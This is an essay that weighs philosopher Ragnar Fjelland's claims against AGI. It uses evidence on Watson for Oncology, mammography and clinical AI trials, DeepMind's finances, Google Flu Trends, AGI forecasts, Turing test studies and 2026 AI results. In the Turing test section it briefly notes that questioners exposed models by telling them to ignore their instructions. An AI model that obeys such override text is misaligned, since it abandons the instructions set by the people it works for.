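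By then, Hernandez and Greenwald (2018) reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or cut back Watson projects. According to the trade magazine MM+M, the whole Watson Health division brought in nearly $1 billion in revenue but made no profit. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for just over $1 billion. IBM had paid $2.6 billion for Truven, one of the companies it bought to build the division.

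### What agreement with doctors can show

Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its recommended treatment matched that of a panel of doctors. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine non-randomised studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients. Their headline figure of 81.52% covers only 1,807 of these patients and includes cases where Watson had marked the doctors' choice either green (recommended) or orange (for consideration). If only green counts, concordance among all 2,463 patients falls to 52.74%. A program can raise its score on the looser measure by marking more treatments orange, and it would score 100% if it marked them all orange.

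Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of the product and reported concordance from 23.2% to 95.83%. The highest figure comes from a study in China that included just 24 patients with ovarian cancer, 23 of whom had a match. That study also found a match for only 5 of 42 patients with stomach cancer (11.9%), which is below the minimum Wu and colleagues give.

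Local conditions caused much of this variation. In a South Korean study of colorectal cancer, concordance for patients whose disease had spread fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after insurance began to cover newer drugs, because doctors switched to them while Watson kept recommending the older treatments. In a Chinese study of lung cancer, concordance was 65.8%, and the researchers calculated that adding two locally used alternatives to Watson's options would have raised it to 93.2%.

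High concordance would not show that patients benefit, either. Suppose each of 100 patients has two possible treatments, and doctors choose the better one for 80 of them. A program that disagrees with the doctors 20 times might correct 15 of their mistakes and make five of its own, which would make it right for 90 patients. Or it might correct five and make 15, and be right for only 70. Concordance is 80% in both cases, so telling the two programs apart requires knowing what happened to the patients.

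Agreement can also rise because doctors follow Watson's advice. Wu and colleagues include an American study of 88 breast cancer cases in which oncologists new to breast cancer agreed with Watson 62.5% of the time without its help and 87.9% with it. Agreement among breast cancer specialists stayed at 80.8%. At a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. This may have been the best use anyone found for the product, since the alternative was treatment by generalists, but the high agreement does not show whether the advice was good.

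Three studies looked at survival and found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived longer. In one, on stomach cancer, the averages were 30.0 and 16.4 months. But patients who are too ill for a standard treatment are more likely to get something else, and also more likely to die early. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for one of the colorectal studies, where advanced disease was associated with both lower concordance and shorter survival. Fjelland's point about correlation and causation applies here. Testing whether Watson's advice helped patients required an intervention, such as giving the advice to some doctors at random and withholding it from others, and none of the 26 studies did this. One possible reason appears in Norden's slides, where he warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" now that IBM was selling the product around the world.

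### Why Watson did poorly

Fjelland thinks IBM had an oversimplified picture of what doctors do, and that this is at least part of the explanation. Some of the evidence supports him. Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, told Strickland that Watson could pick out the main result of a clinical study, but that doctors often change their practice because of something else in the article. His example was a drug that regulators approved after tests on 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors began testing all their lung cancer patients for the relevant gene, but a system that went by statistics would hardly have changed its advice because of four people.

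Zhou and colleagues describe two cases in which doctors took account of circumstances that Watson missed. One patient had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The standard cancer treatment could have made the tuberculosis spread rapidly, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first. Another patient's blood test suggested poor kidney function, and Watson ruled out a common drug combination. The doctors suspected a temporary dip, repeated the test a week later and went ahead with the drugs. These are good examples of the context Fjelland has in mind. But, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, one can also give a program facts about tuberculosis and repeat tests.

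Other difficulties had less to do with human understanding. Ari Caroline of Memorial Sloan Kettering told Gary Marcus, in a podcast from Aventine, that doctors often describe the real diagnosis in free text because the coded parts of a record exist mainly for billing. Reading such notes takes background knowledge, so Fjelland could count this in his favour, but he would have to show that the limits of language software in the 2010s were permanent. The lack of trials was as much a problem for the bladder cancer specialists as for Watson, and having bodies did not help them know which treatment worked. Fjelland's philosophy also does not explain why a program trained in New York recommended drugs that patients in China could not buy.

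IBM also sold Watson for Oncology too early, and began marketing it in Asia when it covered only a handful of cancers. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, told Strickland that IBM had come in "with marketing first, product second". A more cautious company would have had the same technical problems, but fewer people would have seen them as a failed revolution.

Strickland points to a difficulty that fits Fjelland's views on causation better. If Watson had found in old records that one type of patient did better on a particular drug, doctors would have treated this as a mere correlation because no controlled study supported it. With Watson for Oncology, IBM relied on expert opinion instead, so it built something close to the expert systems that Dreyfus had criticised. Wu and colleagues call it a knowledge-based system with "limited" machine learning. Specialists had to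 turn their judgement about bladder cancer into green, orange and red, which is the kind of task Dreyfus thought experts do badly.

Even so, simpler programs of this kind matched doctors more closely. Wu and colleagues report that OncoDoc2, which French hospitals used for breast cancer, agreed with doctors in more than 90% of cases, and that a German program for prostate cancer agreed in 99%. These programs followed written guidelines step by step, and did best where the guidelines covered the case. Watson for Oncology's record is therefore mixed evidence even about expert systems, and little evidence about systems that learn from patients' outcomes.

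### Later trials of medical AI

Mammography shows why systems need to be tested in real use. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner has described how an earlier generation of software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms did well in laboratory tests but disappointed in clinics. In one very large study, biopsies rose by about 20%, while detected cancers rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per thousand women. Radiologists using the software may have become less vigilant.

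*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports a randomised trial of a newer system among about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, a radiologist read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read only those that a neural network had rated highest-risk. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading work. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

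The trial did not show that fewer women died, but it did count cancers, whereas the Watson studies measured how often the system agreed with doctors. The result is consistent with Fjelland's argument, because reading mammograms is a clear case of artificial narrow intelligence (ANI). But it is evidence against treating Watson as typical of what AI can do in medicine.

Language models are a harder case for Fjelland, since one model can advise on almost any complaint. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested an OpenAI model over 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The model checked clinicians' notes as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for serious concerns. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians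 who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not clearly differ between the two groups. OpenAI took part in the study, and the main measure was again doctors' judgement, though these doctors were looking for mistakes, not just agreement. The model also relied on clinicians to question and examine the patients, so the study does not show that it could have done their whole job.

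### DeepMind's losses

Fjelland also cites DeepMind's finances as practical evidence against the milestones. The company lost $154 million in 2016, $341 million in 2017 and $572 million in 2018, and he writes that these losses "are hardly a sign of success". He took the figures from Marcus's *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but Marcus drew a different conclusion. He asked whether the losses meant that AI was falling apart, and answered "Not at all", since research costs money and DeepMind was doing more of it every year. The losses total $1.07 billion, roughly what Marcus says the Large Hadron Collider costs in a year. Marcus thought Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, could easily afford this, and wrote that nobody should count DeepMind out.

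Marcus shared Fjelland's doubts about the method. He thought DeepMind relied too heavily on deep reinforcement learning, which needed huge amounts of data and had found no large-scale commercial use. He warned that "what works for Go may not work" for problems such as cancer and clean energy. Fjelland quotes this warning but introduces it with the words "DeepMind has discovered that", which presents Marcus's doubt as the company's finding. Marcus reported no such discovery, and added that it could simply be a matter of time.

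DeepMind already had a result on cancer when Fjelland submitted his paper. In January 2020, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues from Google and DeepMind published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*. On past mammograms from the United States and Britain, their system missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists who had originally read the scans. It had learned from labelled images without reinforcement learning, so DeepMind was not tied to the method that had worked for Go.

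Deep reinforcement learning went further in clean energy than Marcus's warning suggested. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network in a simulator to control a tokamak, a machine that confines very hot plasma with magnets for nuclear fusion research. The network then controlled the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak in Lausanne and held the plasma in several different shapes. Fusion is still far from supplying cheap electricity, but the network worked on a physical machine, where small errors in the simulation could have ruined the result.

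DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, but in 2020 its revenue tripled to £826 million and it made a profit of £44 million. It was also profitable in 2021 and 2022. Neither the profits nor the earlier losses are good evidence of whether its research succeeded, because its revenue came from other Alphabet companies that paid for that research. In 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and the combined organisation now develops the Gemini language models. Marcus had predicted in 2019 that DeepMind would be well placed to change direction if the field did.

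## Predictions: the forecasts Fjelland criticised and his own

Fjelland says that spectacular breakthroughs have led people to expect AGI "within the next few decades", but he doesn't quote anyone who gives a date for it or cite any survey of researchers. Most of the claims he attacks come from popular books and are too vague to check. His own claims about what computers cannot do are more definite, and several have proved wrong.

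### Big Data and Google Flu Trends

In their book *Big Data*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier predicted that computers would augment or replace human judgement in many areas "sooner than we may think". More than a billion people now use AI, so computers certainly augment human judgement. But the prediction could hardly have failed, because it gave no date or list of tasks.

Fjelland objects more to Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's view of knowledge. The Big Data approach uses statistics to find correlations in very large data sets. In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, argued in "The End of Theory" that correlations are enough, and that hypotheses, causal models and tests are becoming obsolete. He soon retreated from his boldest claims. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier did not go as far, but thought we can often do without causes, since "Big Data is about what, not why".

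Fjelland's main counterexample is Google Flu Trends, which from 2008 used Google searches to estimate the spread of flu. Doctors' reports took a week or two to reach the health authorities, while searches were available at once. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier open their book with the swine flu outbreak of 2009 and present Google's method as a success. But in early 2013 Google's estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official American figure.

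Fjelland reports this error correctly but leaves out a more damaging one. The original version of Flu Trends completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the outbreak the book opens with. Google then revised the model, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points about past flu. A match with a one-in-a-million chance of arising by coincidence would therefore turn up about 50 times, and Flu Trends used just 45 terms. Some searches matched only because they also peaked in winter. The engineers removed searches about high school basketball by hand, but the model still partly detected winter rather than flu. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting further searches, which changed what people searched for.

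The searches did contain useful information, since combining Flu Trends with a simple projection from older official figures gave a smaller error than either alone. In the last two years of the comparison, the average error was 0.49 percentage points for Flu Trends, 0.31 for the projection and 0.23 for the two combined. In *Twitter* (2014), a short reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues wrote that the problems of Flu Trends were not inherent to big data. The case is therefore good evidence against Anderson, who wanted correlations to replace other methods, but weaker evidence against using large amounts of data alongside those methods. Google closed the public site in 2015 and offered its search data to health researchers (Google Research, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015).

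Google has since returned to forecasting flu, with a system that uses a language model to write and improve forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that, in a test on past COVID-19 hospital admissions, Google's average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the official combined forecast. Live forecasts are a harder test because nobody knows the answers yet. Google Research (2026) reports that its weekly forecasts for flu and COVID-19 were at or near the top of the public leaderboards in the 2025–26 season, though the professor who runs the leaderboards was also a consultant on the project. These results may not last, since *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no single type of model consistently beat the others.

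Another of Fjelland's examples needs correcting. He describes a system that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies, until its makers discovered that it was detecting snow in the background. The example illustrates a real danger, but Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who published it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), deliberately chose training pictures that would produce this flaw. They wanted to see whether people would notice that the system was bad.

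### Hype and its harms

Fjelland thinks the pursuit of profit explains some of the exaggeration, and IBM's promises for Watson support this view. He also cites Jaron Lanier, a critic from inside Silicon Valley, who sees the belief in superintelligence and scientific immortality as a new religion. This may describe some believers well, but their belief could still be true, whatever their reasons for holding it.

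His last and most useful explanation is that people who say a computer can do some human activity often have too simple a picture of that activity, so they overestimate the technology because they underestimate humans. One can check this by looking at how people actually do the activity, as with Watson and the cancer doctors. People can also make the opposite mistake. Those who thought that no machine could play Go well had overestimated what the game requires.

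Fjelland could have found better targets among AI researchers and executives. In *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* (2019), Marcus recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. By 2019 no radiologist had lost a job to deep learning, and many countries were short of radiologists. Elon Musk had promised driverless cars by 2020. Because these forecasts had dates, they could be proved wrong. Marcus also notes that publicity helps researchers get funding, which extends Fjelland's point about profit to universities.

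Fjelland fears that we will "replace something that works well with something that is inferior". In 2020 he says little about where this has happened. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, he turns to the loss of skills. He describes an airliner whose autopilot switched off on the approach to Buffalo. The captain pulled the control column back when he should have pushed it forward, and the plane crashed, killing all 49 people on board. (Fjelland dates the crash to 1989, but it happened in 2009.) He also describes a cruise ship that ran aground in 1995 after its satellite antenna failed and the crew sailed off course for some thirty hours without noticing. These are good examples of people relying too much on equipment that usually works. But neither crew had to believe in AGI to make these mistakes, so the accidents do not show that this belief is harmful.

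### What researchers expected

Researchers were more cautious than the popular books. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would reach a high level of general intelligence. The median answer was an even chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers a stricter question, which was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was an even chance within 45 years, or by about 2061.

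*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports another survey from late 2019, a few months before Fjelland submitted his paper. Researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Those who had also taken part in 2016 moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change could be due to chance. So the typical researcher did not think that AGI was "just around the corner", and Fjelland was arguing against a popular impression and against enthusiasts.

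Forecast dates have since moved closer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date for an even chance fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and that researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models based on computing power, in the 2030s. These forecasts are beliefs, and a 13-year change in one year suggests that they are not very stable. They also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The same researchers gave much later dates, 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey, for when machines would be able to take over all human labour.

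In 2024, Fjelland discussed a forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* says that Kurzweil expects computers to match human intelligence by about 2045. Kurzweil's date for that is 2029, and 2045 is his date for the "Singularity", when he expects machine intelligence to far exceed ours. His forecast is therefore bolder than Fjelland reports and will be easier to test.

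### Driving, lending and negotiating

The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted that computers would outdo people at driving through streets full of pedestrians, lending money to strangers and negotiating deals. He wrote that these jobs require us to judge other people's emotions and desires, and that if emotions are only "biochemical algorithms", computers can learn to decipher them. Fjelland replies that if Harari's thoughts are only the result of such algorithms, it is hard to see how they can be true. This is not a strong reply, since a calculator's answers result only from electricity in circuits and are still correct. Roszak's story of the psychiatrist is a better argument against Harari.

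Harari's prediction about driving has proved fairly accurate. In February 2026 the American company Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, with nobody in the driver's seat. In an earlier study of 56.7 million miles of such driving, Waymo's researchers found that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did in the same cities (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). But the cars use detailed maps, and staff can advise them remotely. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many of the cars stopped and blocked the streets.

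The cars would therefore still struggle with one of the tasks in a million-dollar bet that Marcus offered Musk in 2024 about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. Smith (2024) recounts in *LLMs and practical knowledge* that the task was to drive reliably in an unfamiliar place, even in unusual circumstances, with no human help. Other tasks included looking after children in an unfamiliar home and caring for an infirm person. Musk did not accept the bet. Marcus's list is closer than Harari's to what Fjelland means by acting in the world, and nobody has built a machine that can do everything on it.

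Lending needs less insight into people than Harari supposed, since banks had long used credit scores to lend to strangers. In negotiation, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a game in which players make and break alliances in conversation (*Science*, 2022). Its result shows that a machine can bargain successfully, but only within a game.

### Mitsuku and the Turing test

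One of Fjelland's own predictions was that computers cannot pass the Turing test "because they are not in the world". In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that fooling 30% of questioners for five minutes, which people often treat as the pass mark, was Turing's forecast for about the year 2000 and not his criterion. Fjelland uses the stricter standard that the questioner must be unable to tell the two apart.

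His evidence was a chatbot called Mitsuku, a five-time winner of the annual Loebner Prize for the most humanlike program. He asked it whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. Mitsuku answered correctly and called the question dumb, but could not say why. When he pressed it, it asked why it existed. He writes that any child could have explained why the question was dumb. But Mitsuku relied on replies that its programmer had written by hand, which made it closer to the rule-based programs of Dreyfus's day than to a neural network, so its failure is weak evidence about computers in general.

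In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each questioner chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked the one who seemed human. Over 1,023 games, questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. ELIZA's low score is evidence that the questioners weren't just guessing, which could also produce scores near 50%.

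GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did this well only when told to act like a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without these instructions, they scored 36% and 38%. In a further experiment with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 scored 59% and LLaMa 56% with the same instructions. The questioners were not experts, and Jones and Bergen suggest that specialists, or people with more at stake, might do better.

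Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing machines, probably because models are trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. This is particularly awkward for Fjelland, because such questions should work well if lacking a body makes machines easy to identify. Questioners did best when they typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions. Growing up in a culture does not seem to be necessary for passing the test either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a leading language model passed in Finland, where it had to imitate people from a small language community. The result depended partly on the prompt and on how much the participants knew about AI.

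So Fjelland's prediction was wrong, at least for the usual form of the test. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and they do not conclude that the models have human intelligence. Only 12% of questioners had asked the kind of knowledge and reasoning questions Turing had in mind. Fjelland could now accept their view and reject the test, but he had used it himself to show that computers do not understand.

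### Causal questions

Fjelland also agreed with Pearl and Mackenzie that computers could not pass a "mini-Turing test", which requires answering questions about cause and effect as easily as a three-year-old. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes which. It was right 97% of the time. It also correctly answered 92% of a set of questions about what would have happened if something had been different.

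A model might have memorised such answers from its training data. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, therefore used variables with no meaning and described only which were correlated. Sometimes correlations alone can rule out a cause. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both correlate with wet grass but not with each other. Wet grass can't cause both, because then rain and the sprinkler would normally correlate too. Fjelland's claim that correlations cannot separate cause from effect is right about two variables but too strong for three. The 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested did little better than chance, so in 2023 his doubts still had some support.

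Newer systems can also choose experiments, which is closer to the intervention Fjelland requires. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. It designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while another program ran them. On each task, it needed less than half the computing power of the best of 24 human experts. Google Research used its forecasting system on a simulated zebrafish, for which it had the wiring diagram but not the rules governing the connections. The system proposed nerve circuits linking what the fish saw to how it moved, and these still worked when researchers showed the fish new patterns. Fjelland could object that all this took place inside computers, but it shows that computers can answer causal questions.

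### "Always remain unreliable"

By 2024 Fjelland had called ChatGPT's performance impressive. But in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* he argued that a computer is not in the world and therefore cannot distinguish an object from its representation, or reality from appearance. He concluded that chatbots "will therefore always remain unreliable".

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people and that some earlier model had got wrong. The best five answered 96–98% correctly on one try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, on repeated tries and slightly changed versions of the questions. Small error rates add up this way. A system with a 97% chance of being right on each of five independent tries will get all five right only 86% of the time.

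This supports Fjelland's description of chatbots as unreliable more than it supports his explanation. People who use chatbots for long tasks should take that unreliability seriously. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. That may be because the models are still poor at processing images, which is a more ordinary explanation than their lack of a body.

Models without bodies also differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4% and declined to answer the rest. If being outside the world caused this unreliability, one would expect the two models to be more alike. Fjelland also does not say how often a chatbot would have to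 be right to count as reliable, so his "always" is as hard to test as "sooner than we may think".

### The results of 2026 on Fjelland's own terms

Fjelland allows that computers can succeed in the "world of science", so he can accept that an AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, the proof language that AlphaProof also uses. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

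The proof is a bigger problem for Smith, who wrote in 2024 that research, including pure mathematics, depends on tacit knowledge, and that this would defeat attempts to advance science with AI. Smith could point out that Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, but Alpöge also said that Claude was far ahead by the end (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

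Large programming jobs are a mixed case. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how AI agents translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. As in mathematics, software can check much of this work automatically. Decisions about what a program should do for its users are harder to check this way, but most of those decisions had already been made in the old program.

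Forecasting and persuasion lie further outside the world of science. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). In a separate comparison, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best programs by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The lead had been 20 points in spring 2025. Smith applies the argument about unrepresentative data to stock exchanges too, but human forecasters have the same difficulty.

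Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. No rulebook defines a good charity appeal, and the donors were not part of a game. Still, these systems worked only through conversation and did nothing like caring for an infirm person.

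Fjelland can reply that performance is not understanding. A program may persuade people to give money without knowing what it is like to be poor. These results don't refute that reply, but his own arguments limit how far he can use it. In 2020 he offered Mitsuku's bad answers as evidence that computers have no understanding, and, as with Watson, he can't count failures as evidence without counting successes too. He also defines AGI only by its generality, so progress toward it depends on the range of things a machine can do, and that range has grown a great deal since 2020.
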